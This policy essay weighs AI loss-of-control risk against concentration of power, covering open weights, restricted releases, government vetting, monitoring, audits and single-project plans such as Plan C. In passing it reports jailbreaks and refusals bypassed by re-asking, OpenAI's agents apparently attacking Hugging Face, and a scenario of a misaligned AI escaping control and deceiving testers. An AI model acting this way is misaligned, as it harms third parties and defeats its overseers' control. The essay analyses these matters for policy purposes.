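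Buterin argues that closer coupling between people and AI will eventually let people keep pace. There is little evidence for this yet, and even if he is right, it may come too late. If dangerous superintelligence arrives within three years, as some expect, people would have to supervise it mostly with the screens, keyboards and judgement they have now.

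## Which policies reduce one danger and increase the other?

If dangerous AI arrives before people have better ways to supervise it, governments and companies will have to rely on policies they can adopt now. Many of these limit how many people hold powerful AI, which makes the AI easier to watch and switch off but gives whoever holds it an advantage over everyone else. Releasing a model's weights tends to reduce that advantage but make the AI harder to watch and switch off.

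### Releasing the weights

A company that runs a model on its own computers can record what people ask, block some requests, ban users and withdraw the model. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests frontier models, notes in *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* that a developer permanently loses these options when it publishes the weights. The developer can train the model to refuse harmful requests beforehand, but anyone with the weights can often train the refusals away. AISI's testers didn't need to retrain DeepSeek V4-Pro, a Chinese open model, because it sometimes refused hacking tasks but complied after they asked a few more times. The Decoder, an AI news site, reports that Kimi K3 helped British and American government testers develop attacks without refusing.

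These examples are about people misusing a model, and the link with loss of control is less direct. Suppose a developer discovers after release that its model pursues the wrong goal in some rare situation. If only the developer runs the model, it can switch the model off the same day. If thousands of organisations have copies, it can only publish a warning and hope they act on it. The AI Kill Switch Act, a bill Zvi discusses in *AI #179 Part 2*, would require large AI companies to be able to shut their models down in a crisis. On his quick reading, the bill exempts open models because nobody could build a kill switch for them.

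On the other hand, open models trail closed ones, so the first system capable of taking control would probably be on its developer's computers. The models that attacked Hugging Face were closed. Publishing weights also lets outsiders study a model in ways they can't through a website, and AISI says some of its safety research depends on this. Outsiders might find a dangerous tendency that the developer missed, or a secret loyalty that the developer built in.

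Open weights do more to guard against rule by a few, because no company can change or withdraw a copy that someone else holds, and they also create competition. Uren (2026), in *China Is Winning The Open-Weight AI War*, reports that in August 2026 open models handled 60 percent of American usage on OpenRouter, a service that passes requests to many models. Closed American models can cost up to 30 times as much per token. The 60 percent figure excludes companies that run open models on their own machines and those that buy directly from OpenAI or Anthropic, so it is a poor guide to the whole market, but it shows that many customers have an alternative.

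Most of these open models are Chinese, and the congressional report that Uren discusses warns that China is deliberately making other countries dependent on it. Open models create less dependence than closed ones, however. Anysphere, which makes the coding program Cursor, built its own model on Moonshot's Kimi K2.5. If Moonshot cut off American customers, Anysphere could keep running the copy it has, though it would need another supplier for the next version.

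Even so, having the same model doesn't give people as much power as the owner of a data centre has, and neither do the laptops Buterin recommends.

### The July 2026 open letter

In summer 2026, the Trump administration was considering a ban on Chinese open models. On July 24, a group of companies led by Nvidia and Microsoft responded with an open letter, *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (Microsoft, 2026). The programmer Simon Willison counted 235 signatories (*Open letters about AI development*, 2026). The August list included Google, Amazon, Meta, SpaceX and OpenAI, which signed late, but not Anthropic.

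The signatories argue that open weights create competition among model developers and among the companies that sell chips, cloud computing and applications. Customers can adapt an open model without being tied to one provider. If everyone relied on a few closed models, each would be a single point of failure and might fail in ways that outsiders could not detect. Attackers already use advanced AI, so defenders need models that are about as capable. The signatories admit that developers lose control of published weights and that modified copies are hard to trace. They ask the government to give start-ups and researchers more computing power, to avoid "premature restrictions", and to tie protections to "real and demonstrated harms".

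Many signatories would profit from this. Nvidia sells chips to anyone who wants to run a model, and Zvi attributes its support partly to commercial motives. Such motives are a good reason to check the arguments, but they don't refute them. OpenAI and Google also signed, even though their best models are closed.

According to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*, Hugging Face used GLM-5.2, an open model from the Chinese company Z.ai, to help defend itself against OpenAI's agents. Hugging Face's chief executive, Clem Delangue, says that a system that stops one attack can fend off millions more. Papadatos, of the safety group SaferAI, calls this overstated, because a ransomware gang can change its tactics within a week and a hospital can't.

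An experiment listed in Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* supports Papadatos. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, used Firefox, a browser whose code is public. When its developers fix a security flaw, anyone can read the corrected code before users receive the update. GLM-5.3 turned such fixes into working attacks on six releases, for roughly $1,000 each. The developers had already fixed these flaws, so a better model for finding flaws would not have helped them, but getting the updates to users faster would have.

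Naam notes that many current attacks come from people who have "jailbroken" closed commercial models, using deceptive prompts to get around their safeguards. But the developer of a closed model can ban those people and fix the weakness.

The weakest part of the letter is its request to wait for demonstrated harm. Waiting is sensible for a product that its maker can recall, but with open weights, the first demonstration might come from a model that thousands of people already have. Zvi argues that no law can let anyone publish any open model they like and also prevent catastrophes. He is right if some future open model would be dangerous enough. But that doesn't show that today's models are that dangerous, and banning them would give up real competition to prevent a harm that may not yet be possible.

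*Beyond the Binary* (2026) argues for a middle path. Moonshot's decision to leave offensive hacking skills out of Kimi 3.1's training data would be one version. Another would be for a developer to give defenders access to a model several months before publishing its weights. Either approach works better than a single rule for all open models, but only if somebody competent tests each model before release.

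### How far behind are open models?

In its broadest estimate, from May 2026, Epoch AI found that the best open models had trailed the best closed ones by an average of four months since January. The gap on its index of overall ability was 8 points, about the difference between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. In October 2025, it had estimated an average lag of around three months.

AISI published a separate estimate for hacking in July 2026, after testing GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro. On 70 short tasks, GLM-5.2 did about as well as the best closed models from four months earlier, and DeepSeek V4-Pro matched one from five months earlier. AISI also tested them on a simulated company network, where a full attack has 32 steps and would take a human expert about 20 hours. GLM-5.2 got as far as a closed model released nearly seven months before it. DeepSeek V4-Pro did worse on the network, but each attempt cost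 only about $1.19, compared with $46 for GLM-5.2 and $85 for the closed Claude models.

AISI concluded from these results that open models were four to seven months behind on hacking, down from six to ten months through most of 2025. In October, Epoch AI estimated that the newer GLM-5.3 was six to seven months behind. The two groups used different tests, so Epoch AI's higher estimate is not good evidence that the gap has grown.

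A four-month lag means that today's best open model matches a closed model from four months ago, not that an open model will match today's best closed model in four months. *How far behind is open-source AI?* (yaroslavvb, 2026) gives an example from another index, on which GLM-5.2 scored 51, equal to GPT-5.4 from 3.4 months earlier. By then, the best closed model had reached 60. Closed developers also keep some of their best models private, so the true gap is larger than public comparisons show.

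For people worried about misuse, the lag between closed and open models is time to prepare. Suppose a hospital needs nine months to replace its vulnerable software once a closed model can attack it. The hospital would be exposed for two months if open models catch up in seven months, and for five months if they catch up in four. Anthropic's Mythos Preview, which made one of the largest jumps in hacking ability that AISI had seen, appeared in April 2026. If AISI's lag of four to seven months held, an open equivalent would appear between August and November. But AISI warns that its results do not predict whether open models will repeat that jump, and The Decoder reports that Kimi K3 was still far behind the leading American models at developing attacks.

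A short lag is better news for people worried about rule by a few. A company that leads by only four months has little time to turn its lead into lasting control, and its customers and governments can soon get something similar elsewhere. But this protection depends on the gap in ability, not on the number of months. If automated research made progress ten times faster, a four-month lead would be worth 40 months of progress at the earlier pace, and the leader might be far too strong for anyone to check. Four months would still be uncomfortably short for defenders such as the hospital, which needs nine months.

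### Who was allowed to use Mythos and Astra?

Defenders can get more time to prepare if developers give them a strong model first. In April 2026, Anthropic decided that Claude Mythos Preview was too good at hacking for general release. It instead offered the model to about 50 organisations through Project Glasswing, whose launch partners included Apple, Google, Microsoft, Nvidia, JPMorganChase and the Linux Foundation. By June the partners had found more than 10,000 serious security flaws, according to Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026), and the company was adding about 150 organisations from more than 15 countries.

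Many people who never used Mythos gained some protection from this, because a repair to widely used software protects everyone who runs it. Anthropic estimates that for most partners, a major attack could affect more than 100 million people. But not all of the 10,000 flaws have been fixed, and Anthropic says that checking, reporting and fixing flaws is now slower than finding them. It also thinks that hundreds of thousands of organisations, researchers and software maintainers will probably need such tools. Even if the number is only 200,000, Glasswing had reached about one in a thousand of them.

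The partners could secure their own products first and learn to work with a model that their smaller competitors could not buy. Several were already among the largest companies in the world. Anthropic had a good reason to choose them, because so many people depend on their software, but choosing partners on that basis will nearly always favour organisations that are already powerful.

OpenAI made a similar choice in September with GPT-6 Astra, its first model to reach the "Critical" level for hacking ability. Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026) reported that only a small group of testers would get the model's most advanced cybersecurity features. According to Fortune (2026), the group included the US government and companies in an existing trusted access programme, but OpenAI declined to name the organisations. Fortune also reported that OpenAI sees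 sales of defensive cybersecurity as a critical source of revenue, which means the company was deciding who should receive a form of protection that it also sells.

OpenAI's general terms for trusted access prohibit customers from sharing their access or testing systems without permission. Such terms let a company cut off a customer that misuses the model, but OpenAI would probably find them harder to enforce against an intelligence agency.

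Buterin considers it less bad to restrict uses than users. By that standard, OpenAI's handling of Astra was mixed, because the company limited both what the public could do with the model and who could have the full version. In his January 2025 essay, Buterin listed closed source, identity checks, surveillance and locking out large regions of the world as harms that AI rules should try not to encourage.

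Giving defenders a head start still seems justified in both cases, because releasing everything at once would have given attackers the same abilities on the same day. The harm to everyone else depends on how long the head start lasts and whether they can see who has it. Anthropic named its launch partners and described how it chose the later ones, which makes favouritism easier to notice. With Astra, nobody outside OpenAI could check whether it had chosen the organisations that most needed protection or the ones that would pay the most.

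### When the government decides

On June 12, 2026, the US Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to block all foreign nationals from its two newest models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. The order covered foreigners living in the United States and even Anthropic's own foreign employees. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) says the company had to switch the models off for everyone in order to comply.

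The government's letter gave no specific details of the danger. RANE (2026), a risk intelligence firm, says the order reportedly came after Amazon described a jailbreak that gave access to Mythos 5. Anthropic replied that the technique it had seen amounted to asking a model to read some code and fix its flaws, and that other public models could do the same. Outsiders could not tell who was right. In a June 30 notice reposted by Willison (2026), Anthropic said that the department had lifted the controls and that the company planned to start restoring access the next day.

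OpenAI's GPT-5.6 met a similar obstacle that month. TechSpot's *OpenAI's GPT-5.6 gets staggered release after Trump administration cites national security concerns* reports that the administration wanted US intelligence agencies to look for threats before hostile governments and criminals could use the model. Officials approved customers case by case, and *GPT-5.6 Lands in Limbo* reports that they approved around 20 organisations, which OpenAI didn't name. OpenAI called the arrangement voluntary, but Tom's Hardware's sources say Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick had warned Sam Altman not to release the model without approval.

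OpenAI released GPT-5.6 to the public on July 9, after government tests and about two weeks after the limited preview began. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) called this a green light from the administration. A White House official disputed the term, saying "no such permission is required or granted". The official also pointed out that an executive order of June 2 bars mandatory licensing.

A two-week delay is worth it if the tests found something serious. Elected governments also have a better claim than companies to decide what risks the public should bear. Anthropic itself says the government should be able to block unsafe releases through a fair and transparent process that is set out in law and based on technical facts.

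The June process had few of those qualities. If the government doesn't officially grant permission, a company has no refusal to appeal, and the public has no list of reasons to examine. There is no public evidence that the June order was further punishment for Anthropic's dispute with the Department of War, but this is hard to rule out without detailed reasons for the order. In *AI #176 Part 2*, Zvi quotes an interview in which Sriram Krishnan, the president's departing AI adviser, was asked whether a future Democratic government could use the same export controls as a pretext to hold back AI. Krishnan answered that he didn't think about future governments. Anyone worried about concentrated power has to consider future governments, because every later president could inherit the precedent.

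In August, the administration settled on a more regular system, which Dahlkamp, Bordelon and Haslett (2026), in *White House AI vetting plan to exempt lower-cost 'open' models*, describe as a framework for voluntary review. Ramkumar (2026), in *White House AI Guidelines Exempt U.S. Open Models From Government Review*, adds that it applies to closed American models with the most advanced hacking skills, and that executives think skipping the review would be risky. By October, the government had not published the framework. Conner (2026), in *The Many Open Questions*, calls it a de facto licensing system and says it is unclear which models it covers.

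Exempting open models from pre-release testing protects competition, but safety testing before release matters most for these models because their developers can't correct them afterward, as they could a closed model. The exemption is easier to defend while open models are months behind closed ones, since testers will already have seen similar abilities, but it would be hard to defend if an open model reached the frontier first.

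### Secrecy

Guarding a model's weights and keeping research secret affect power differently, though they are often treated as one policy. Stolen weights are worse than published ones in one respect, because only the thief gets them. A foreign intelligence service or a criminal gang could then use a frontier model without monitoring and without rivals who have the same model. Good security therefore helps against both dangers, although it also protects the owner's lead.

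The case for secret research is much weaker. Secrecy may slow the race a little by stopping rivals from copying a dangerous method. But it also hides warning signs from people who might have recognised them, and it hides the size of the leader's advantage from governments and anyone else who might need to resist the leader. Single-project proposals would combine strict security with this secrecy on the largest scale.

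A company can keep its model weights secure and still publish what its models can do, what went wrong in tests and who has access. Some secrecy is still necessary, because a detailed recipe for a new attack would help attackers before defenders could act on it. But the dangerous details are usually a small part of what the public needs to know, and a company that keeps everything secret may be protecting its reputation as well as its users.

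### Monitoring users

A developer that monitors how people use its model can stop some attacks as they happen. When Anthropic released Fable 5, it began requiring that customers' data be kept for 30 days so it could investigate jailbreaks. It admitted that this had real downsides with customers. Similar monitoring can catch an AI agent that misbehaves without instruction from its user, so it also helps against loss of control.

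The same records could also enable the mass surveillance that Buterin fears from cloud-based AI, and Anthropic says hundreds of millions of people had access to Fable. A 30-day limit reduces this danger if the company really deletes everything by then, because an official who demands someone's records gets at most a month of them. But a later government could order companies to keep records for longer, and the equipment for collecting them would already be there.

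Restrictions on who may use a model tend to increase monitoring, because companies have to identify their users. The law firm Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* advised developers and their customers to consider whether they need ways to check users' nationality. Buterin's proposals for anonymous access could avoid some of this monitoring, but an anonymous user can't easily prove she is approved unless someone trustworthy has issued her a credential.

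It would be safer to monitor what AI agents do than what people say. A developer could look closely when an agent tries to obtain passwords or enter an unfamiliar computer system, and keep no record of ordinary conversations. This would miss a user who only asks for advice on making a weapon, but it would have covered most of what the agents did to Hugging Face, while collecting much less information that a dictator could use.

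### Export controls

The June order applied export controls to a finished model, but governments more often apply them to chips. On November 16, 2026, the US Commerce Department issued rules to stop Chinese developers from getting round the existing limits by renting American chips in other countries. Associated Press' *Trump Administration Moves to Block China from Indirect Access* (2026) describes the rules as the latest step to limit China's ability to train its best models on US chips. According to UA.News' *US tightens controls on AI technology exports*, exporters will need additional licences for Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand.

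Chip controls could reduce the risk of losing control of AI by putting the leading developers further ahead of their rivals. As with Aschenbrenner's plan, this helps only if those developers spend the extra time on safety and their rivals don't respond by racing harder.

The effect of US chip export controls on the concentration of power depends partly on which government someone fears. With fewer chips, China's government would find it harder to dominate others with AI. But the United States already has a large lead in computing power, and the controls help it keep that lead. They also give American officials a say over companies in countries such as Malaysia and Brazil, whose citizens did not elect those officials.

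Chip controls may also weaken open competition, because many of the best open models are Chinese. In October, the three most used models on OpenRouter were Chinese, according to Reuters' *Trump administration weighs forcing US firms to disclose Chinese AI use*. If the controls seriously slowed Chinese developers, customers could depend more on a few closed American companies. Uren supports the congressional report's recommendation that the United States build up its own open models instead of only obstructing China's. That would partly solve this problem.

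Export controls can do very little about model weights that are already public. Khawam (2026) argues in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* that the controls can still work at the right chokepoints. Chips are a much better chokepoint than weight files, because a chip factory takes years to build and anyone can copy a file in minutes.

### Policies that help against both dangers

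Some policies avoid the trade-off because they let more people see what powerful organisations are doing without giving those people the dangerous model. An outside auditor with enough access can test whether a model tries to escape its limits and whether somebody has hidden a secret loyalty in it. According to Zvi, Altman told reporters that independent federal audits make "a lot of sense". It matters who chooses the auditor, because one who needs the company's permission to publish, or the president's approval to keep the job, might miss the abuses that matter most.

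Incident reporting rules would make companies tell the authorities when an AI system gets out of control or somebody seriously misuses it. The attack on Hugging Face had a victim outside OpenAI that could disclose it. If the agents had broken only into OpenAI's own systems, the public might never have found out. The FRONTIER Act, a bill that two members of Congress introduced in summer 2026, would require incident reports and reports on the risks of models that companies use internally. In Zvi's preliminary account, it would also leave enforcement to one official at the Commerce Department and permanently prevent states from enforcing their own rules. If that official chose not to act, nobody else could, so a bill with reporting rules meant to reduce both dangers could still concentrate power through its enforcement.

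Legal protection for whistleblowers can help against both dangers. An engineer may be the first to notice that a model is deceiving its testers, or that her boss has made it loyal to him. Protecting her costs little and gives nobody else control of the model. But this safeguard will weaken as AI systems replace human researchers.

Verifiable hardware could replace some of that lost oversight. The trusted hardware in Buterin's privacy proposal could also let outsiders confirm that a company or an army uses the model that auditors tested, though it would be just as open to tampering when used this way. A government could misuse chips that it can switch off remotely, so Buterin wants such controls only on industrial equipment, not on people's laptops.

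| Policy | Effect on the risk of losing control | Effect on concentration of power |
|---|---|---|
| Releasing open weights | Mostly increases it, because nobody can recall the copies or keep safeguards on them. Outside research helps somewhat. | Reduces it by breaking monopolies, though owners of large data centres still have an advantage. |
| Limiting the strongest models to approved users | Reduces it by giving defenders time to prepare. | Increases it, especially if the list is secret or the head start has no end. |
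| Protecting weights from theft | Reduces it, because the developer can still monitor the model and switch it off. | Denies thieves a private advantage, but protects the owner's lead. |
| Keeping research secret | Slows copying, but hides warning signs. | Increases it by hiding how far ahead the leader is. |
| Monitoring users | Reduces it by catching misuse and some misbehaving agents. | Increases it by creating records that a government could use against people. |
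| Controlling chip exports | May reduce it if the leading developers use the extra time for safety. | Restrains rival states, but strengthens the exporting government and its companies. |
| Outside audits | Reduce it by finding misaligned behaviour before release. | Reduce it by finding secret loyalties, if the auditors are independent. |
| Incident reporting | Reduces it by letting others learn from failures. | Reduces it by exposing abuse, if more than one authority can act on the reports. |
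| Whistleblower protection | Reduces it while people still work closely with the models. | Reduces it by making plots harder to hide. |
| Verifiable hardware | Reduces it by confirming that the tested model is the one in use. | Reduces it if outsiders can check the hardware and no single party can switch it off. |

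## Why does d/acc object to putting frontier AI in one project?

A single project would combine the strictest of these policies. It would guard the weights of the strongest model, admit only approved users and keep its research secret, while governments stopped everyone else from building anything comparable. People have proposed that a company, a government or an international body run such a project for the sake of safety. Buterin shares the fear behind these proposals but distrusts all of them.

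### The case for one project

Having several developers means having several chances of a disaster. If five companies each have an independent 5 percent chance of building a misaligned system that escapes their control, there is about a 23 percent chance that at least one of them will. A single project would be more dangerous than all five together only if it were more than four times as likely as each company to have such an accident.

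There is reason to expect a single project to have fewer accidents. Without competitors, it could take its time over safety tests. It could also bring most of the best alignment researchers together to study the same model, whereas today a company may have to discover for itself a danger that a competitor already knows about.

A single project would make the AI harder to steal, too. With five companies, a spy only has to steal from the one with the worst security, but a government could guard a single site the way it guards nuclear weapons. A single project could also switch its AI off. When OpenAI noticed in July 2026 that something was wrong, it could halt the tests because it controlled the agents. If five organisations in three countries had been running similar agents, somebody would have had to persuade all five to stop.

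The case for a single project gets stronger as the technology gets more dangerous. If Nielsen's recipes for ruin exist, it is much better for one careful group to find them than for thousands of people to have them. Someone who expects a misaligned superintelligence to kill everyone can reasonably accept a large risk of bad government to prevent that.

### From MAGIC to Plan C

Jason Hausenloy, Andrea Miotti and Claire Dennis proposed the purest version in October 2023. Their Multinational AGI Consortium, or MAGIC, would be the only institution allowed to develop advanced AI. Its member states would enforce a ban on everyone else, leave narrower AI systems alone and share the benefits among themselves. Rival powers could all join, so MAGIC would do more than the other plans to prevent a race between countries. It would also be the hardest to set up, and Hausenloy, Miotti and Dennis did not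 try to work out whether governments could agree on the ban.

Leopold Aschenbrenner instead predicted in *Situational Awareness* (2024) that the US government would be running a national project by 2027 or 2028, because he thought no start-up could handle superintelligence. He argued that the United States could "cash in" part of a large lead over China to spend more time on safety. That November, a commission that advises Congress on China recommended a programme like the Manhattan Project to reach AGI. But the commission wanted to win the race, which shows that a government could adopt a single project without the safety purpose.

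*AI 2027* (2025), a scenario by Daniel Kokotajlo, Scott Alexander and three colleagues, describes how an emergency might turn one company into the single project. The leading American company finds evidence that its best AI system is misaligned, and a whistleblower tells the press. In one ending, the company races on and the AI eventually kills everyone. In the "slowdown" ending, a committee of executives and government officials restricts the system, brings in outside researchers and replaces it with AI whose reasoning people can read. To stay ahead of China during the delay, the president uses the Defense Production Act to give the company most of the computing power held by the other leading American companies, which raises its share of the world's AI computing power from 20 to 50 percent. The writers say they don't endorse many of the actions in this ending, and that it makes optimistic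 assumptions about alignment.

In *Against SURA* (October 31, 2026), Alexander defends a fallback that he calls Plan C. His first choice is "Plan A", a global pause on AI development, ideally lasting decades. If the world fails to agree on a pause, Plan C would have companies that take alignment seriously get as far ahead of the others as they could. On the brink of superintelligence, they would agree to pause together for as long as their joint lead lasted. They would "burn the lead" on alignment research, with help from very advanced AI systems, and release a superintelligence just before a less careful company could overtake them.

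D/acc's objections to a single project mostly apply to Plan C too, though it isn't strictly a single project because several companies could take part. In Buterin's summary, the companies all switch to making one AI as safe as possible, and a handful of people would then decide what kind of superintelligence everyone else had to live with.

### How good is the fallback?

The "SURA" in Alexander's title stands for "Stop Unilaterally, Raise Awareness". Its supporters believe that careful companies should stop building frontier AI, that their employees should quit, and that countries should restrict AI even if other countries don't. Alexander thinks this gives up the fallback for a tiny increase, or none, in the chance of a global pause.

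His argument depends on how much the chance of a global pause would rise if careful companies stopped racing, as some made-up numbers illustrate. Suppose a pause has a 20 percent chance of happening and would give humanity a 95 percent chance of survival. Without a pause, the chance of survival is 70 percent if careful companies are in the lead and 40 percent if they have dropped out. If the careful companies keep racing, the overall chance of survival is 75 percent. If they all stop, and this raises the chance of a pause to 25 percent, the overall chance falls to 54 percent. Stopping would improve the chance of survival only if it raised the chance of a pause above about 64 percent.

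But if, without a pause, careful companies would improve the odds only from 40 to 45 percent, stopping is the better choice once it raises the chance of a pause to 27 percent. So the disagreement is largely about how much good those companies would do with a few months' lead.

In an exchange quoted by Zvi, Alexander gives a really good version of the plan a 90 percent or higher chance of working. Oliver Habryka, who runs the forum LessWrong, replied that it was "extremely wild" to expect anyone to solve alignment with a lead of six to twelve months. Alexander explained that he had started from his overall estimate of doom, 25 percent, and guessed that a really good plan would reduce the risk to a little less than half that. This is a reasonable way to guess, but it isn't a separate estimate of whether the research would succeed.

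The research would also depend on AI systems that nobody had yet shown to be trustworthy. The investigators of the Hugging Face attack faced a small version of this problem when they used GPT-5.6 Sol to analyse what its own copies had done. They could at least read some of the transcripts themselves, but a company with two months left and a system close to superintelligence would have to rely on much more work that it couldn't check.

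### Who checks the project?

Buterin's most basic objection is that the people who would run a single frontier AI project may themselves be the source of the danger. His examples from Covid include the possibility that government-funded research started the pandemic. He also mentions biotech companies that resist public scrutiny, which he considers a milder, often overlooked form of central control.

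Since nobody has established where Covid came from, smallpox is a better example of a laboratory spreading the danger it was studying. The last person known to have died of smallpox, a medical photographer named Janet Parker, fell ill in Birmingham in 1978, after the disease had disappeared everywhere else. She worked above a laboratory that kept the virus and almost certainly caught it from there. But governments responded by centralising further. Laboratories destroyed their stocks or gave them up until only one in the United States and one in the Soviet Union officially held any. There has been no outbreak since, so having fewer holders seems to have made people safer.

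The comparison with smallpox offers limited support for a single AI project. Scientists already knew what smallpox did and how to vaccinate against it, so the two laboratories holding the virus only had to keep it locked up. A single AI project would have to make correct judgements about something new, without rivals to notice its mistakes.

Suppose the project has a 20 percent chance of making a serious mistake that its own staff overlook. If two independent outside teams would each catch such a mistake half the time, the chance of a serious mistake that everyone misses drops to 5 percent. Competing companies can sometimes act as those outside teams. A researcher at one company can publish evidence that a method they all use is unsafe, and customers can leave a developer that ignores the evidence.

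A supporter of MAGIC could reply that the outside teams don't have to be competitors. Each member state could send its own inspectors, and the project could pay a second group of researchers to attack the first group's work. This would probably work better than relying on rivals, who often use the same methods, make the same mistakes and keep their findings to themselves. The reply is good as long as the inspectors can speak freely, but much of the project's advantage would come from secrecy, and its leaders could cite that to let in fewer inspectors or stop them from publishing. In *AI 2027*, the public learns about the misaligned system because an employee breaks the rules.

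### Would rivals race harder?

Buterin spoke about this danger at Devcon in early November 2026. According to *Vitalik Buterin warnt* (Dobler, 2026), he considered it hopeless to try to slow AI and warned that, without an alternative model, AI safety would end in the supremacy of a few. That sounds more pessimistic than his 2025 suggestion of a soft pause. On November 28, he argued against Plan C at greater length in his reply to Alexander.

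Buterin judges the plan by a rule he says he learned from Alexander's older essays, that people should treat others in ways that would make the world better if everyone did the same. A company following Plan C fails this test because it wants a position it would be horrified to see a rival hold. Buterin compares such conflicts to the wars between Catholics and Protestants, in which both sides were sure they were right. He also thinks Plan C is the same in practice as an openly jingoistic plan to win the race, despite its thoughtful tone.

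That last comparison goes a bit too far. A company that stopped just short of superintelligence and spent months on safety would be doing something a jingoist would not. But until it stopped, its rivals couldn't tell its plan from a jingoist's.

Distrust between laboratories could also ruin the plan. EconoTimes' *Buterin Says Closed AI Race Could Put Global Power in Few Hands* (2026) reports Buterin's argument that if several laboratories adopted Plan C, each might treat the others' speed or weaker safeguards as a threat. Two careful companies that are level with each other and two months ahead of everyone else can both pause for two months if they trust each other. If each thinks the other isn't careful enough, neither can safely pause for even a day, because the rival it fears has already caught up. The quarrels between the leaders of OpenAI and Anthropic over whether anyone wants to hand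 control to AI suggest that this trust may be hard to find.

Alexander accepts part of this. In a reply quoted in *Better Analogies to Joining the AI Race* (Pace, 2026), he concedes some risk that the careful companies will fail to agree on a pause. He says he had named a mutual pause including governments as his first choice and a pause among the most careful companies as his second. So he isn't against bargaining with rivals, and he and Buterin disagree mainly about what a company should do when bargaining fails. Buterin's rule is hard to follow in that situation if the rival really is reckless, though the rival will probably call the company reckless too.

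A similar problem arises between countries. Amodei has written that democracies can slow down only as far as their lead over China allows, so they should make the lead as large as possible. In *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing*, Qian, who studies Chinese AI at the research organisation GovAI, describes asking people in Washington how large a lead would be enough and getting no clear answer. Chinese models have consistently trailed American ones in tests over the past year, yet Americans keep hearing that China is catching up or might win. Qian therefore thinks the lead is partly psychological, and that "get ahead first" could become a permanent argument against slowing down.

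This is a serious problem for any plan that relies on stopping while ahead. The people who decide when to stop would have spent years arguing that they must not fall behind, and they could always find a reason to fear that the rival was closer than it looked. A written commitment to stop at a particular level of ability would help if somebody outside the project could enforce it.

The size of the lead is also uncertain. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* estimates that China is six to seven months behind, and that it would be 13 to 14 months behind if it could not follow America closely. Chinese developers save effort by training on the outputs of American models, copying methods that American companies have already proven, and sometimes obtaining secrets. But the lead that matters for Plan C is the one over the nearest company that would refuse to pause, which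 might well be American and much less than seven months behind.

If the estimate is right, a closed American project could roughly double its lead over China just by keeping its models and methods to itself. It would gain time for safety work, but it would also move closer to being able to dominate everyone else, giving China's government more reason to steal the model or attack the project. ChinaTalk concludes, more hopefully, that the United States could slow down and keep most of its lead, because Chinese developers would have less to copy. This also weakens the case for Plan C's race, since careful companies might not need to go as fast as possible to stay ahead.

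### What could outsiders enforce?

Most single-project proposals include a promise to share the benefits. Buterin objects that most of the world could do nothing if the project broke it. According to EconoTimes' *Vitalik Buterin Calls for AI Safeguards Beyond One Company* (2026), he thinks national plans for sharing AI wealth would mainly help citizens of the country where the company operates and leave most people elsewhere with no legally binding claim to that wealth.

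The history of the original Manhattan Project supports this objection. British scientists helped to build the atomic bomb, and in 1944 Roosevelt and Churchill agreed that the two countries would keep working together after the war. In 1946 Congress passed a law that cut Britain off from the research. Although Britain was a close ally with a signed agreement, it could not make the United States honour it. Britain then built its own bomb, which it first tested in 1952. A country outside a single AI project might not have that option, because the project's purpose would be to stop others from building their own.

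MAGIC would do better in principle, because its members would sign a treaty dividing the benefits. But treaties usually hold because the parties can retaliate, and superintelligence might let whoever ran the project ignore retaliation. A safer arrangement would give outsiders something they could withhold from the project before it became powerful.

EconoTimes reports that Buterin's proposed "transparent sandbox" would physically divide a model's weights among several jurisdictions, so that no single organisation had the complete set. If the model could not run without all the pieces, each government would have a veto. A country that lost its share of the benefits could take its piece offline.

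Splitting the weights across continents would make the model slow. If they were in three pieces on three continents, and a signal took 0.3 seconds to pass through all of them and return, a single conversation would get about three tokens a second, because each token requires a full trip. Buterin considers 50 tokens a second tolerable on his laptop. The system could still handle many conversations at once, and people who worry about a fast superintelligence might welcome the delay.

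A bigger weakness is that somebody has to train the model before anyone can divide it, and whoever trains it could keep a copy. The governments could also all agree to misuse it. Even so, the sandbox is a real attempt to get some of the benefits of a single project without a single owner. It's also more demanding than it sounds, because countries that distrust each other would have to build and run it jointly.

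### Would the project give its power back?

In *All Watched Over*, Boaz Barak describes the California hobbyists of the 1970s, who disliked the huge, expensive computers that IBM made for large organisations. They built small, cheap machines because they wanted computers to free people from such organisations. Barak doesn't expect AI to follow the same path by itself, because developers make AI more intelligent by using ever more computing power, data and electricity. He concludes that people have to build the distribution of power into AI from the start. He doubts that centralised means can lead to a decentralised future, and compares the attempt to bloody revolutions, which often end in authoritarian regimes.

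Barak gives an analogy rather than a full argument, but the mechanism can be inferred easily. A group that takes emergency power makes enemies, and giving the power up would leave it exposed to them. The secrecy and obedience that helped it through the emergency also make it harder to remove. Barak adds that the United States did well over 250 years because of its checks and balances, not because all its presidents were saints or geniuses. He works at OpenAI, which would lose a great deal if a government took over frontier AI, and he wrote the essay after a discussion with Sam Altman. However, the argument would apply just as well to a project that OpenAI ran.

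A project with superintelligence might not need anyone's help to keep power, so past leaders who gave up emergency powers are weaker evidence than they seem that it would do the same. Churchill's wartime government had extraordinary control over the British economy, and it left office peacefully after losing the election of July 1945. But it depended on millions of soldiers and workers who expected to vote, and who would probably not have helped it to stay.

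At the end of the slowdown scenario in *AI 2027*, the committee controls the most powerful AI in the world but lets the 2028 presidential election go ahead more or less fairly. *AI 2027* says this can't last, because sooner or later people would demand that the committee hand its power to democratic institutions, and it would have to do so or use its AI to end democracy. The scenario doesn't specify which the committee would choose. So even the more hopeful ending of the best-known scenario depends on a few people deciding to give up their power.

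A group that intends to give power back may also have nothing ready to hand it over to. Zvi says the leaders of AI companies mostly know that people don't want AI to take charge, but have no better plan for what to do once they have an aligned superintelligence. He describes them as talking vaguely about something democratic and hoping to work it out later with the AI's help. The group needs to know when it will give power back, to whom and under what rules. If it settles these questions only after it has won, nobody will be in a position to object to the answers.

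### What Buterin's polls can show

In 2023, Buterin ran nine polls asking whether people would rather see a dangerous technology monopolized or delayed by ten years. He ran them on three platforms, with a company, a government or a multinational body as the monopolist. Respondents preferred delay in all nine polls, and by at least two to one in seven of them.

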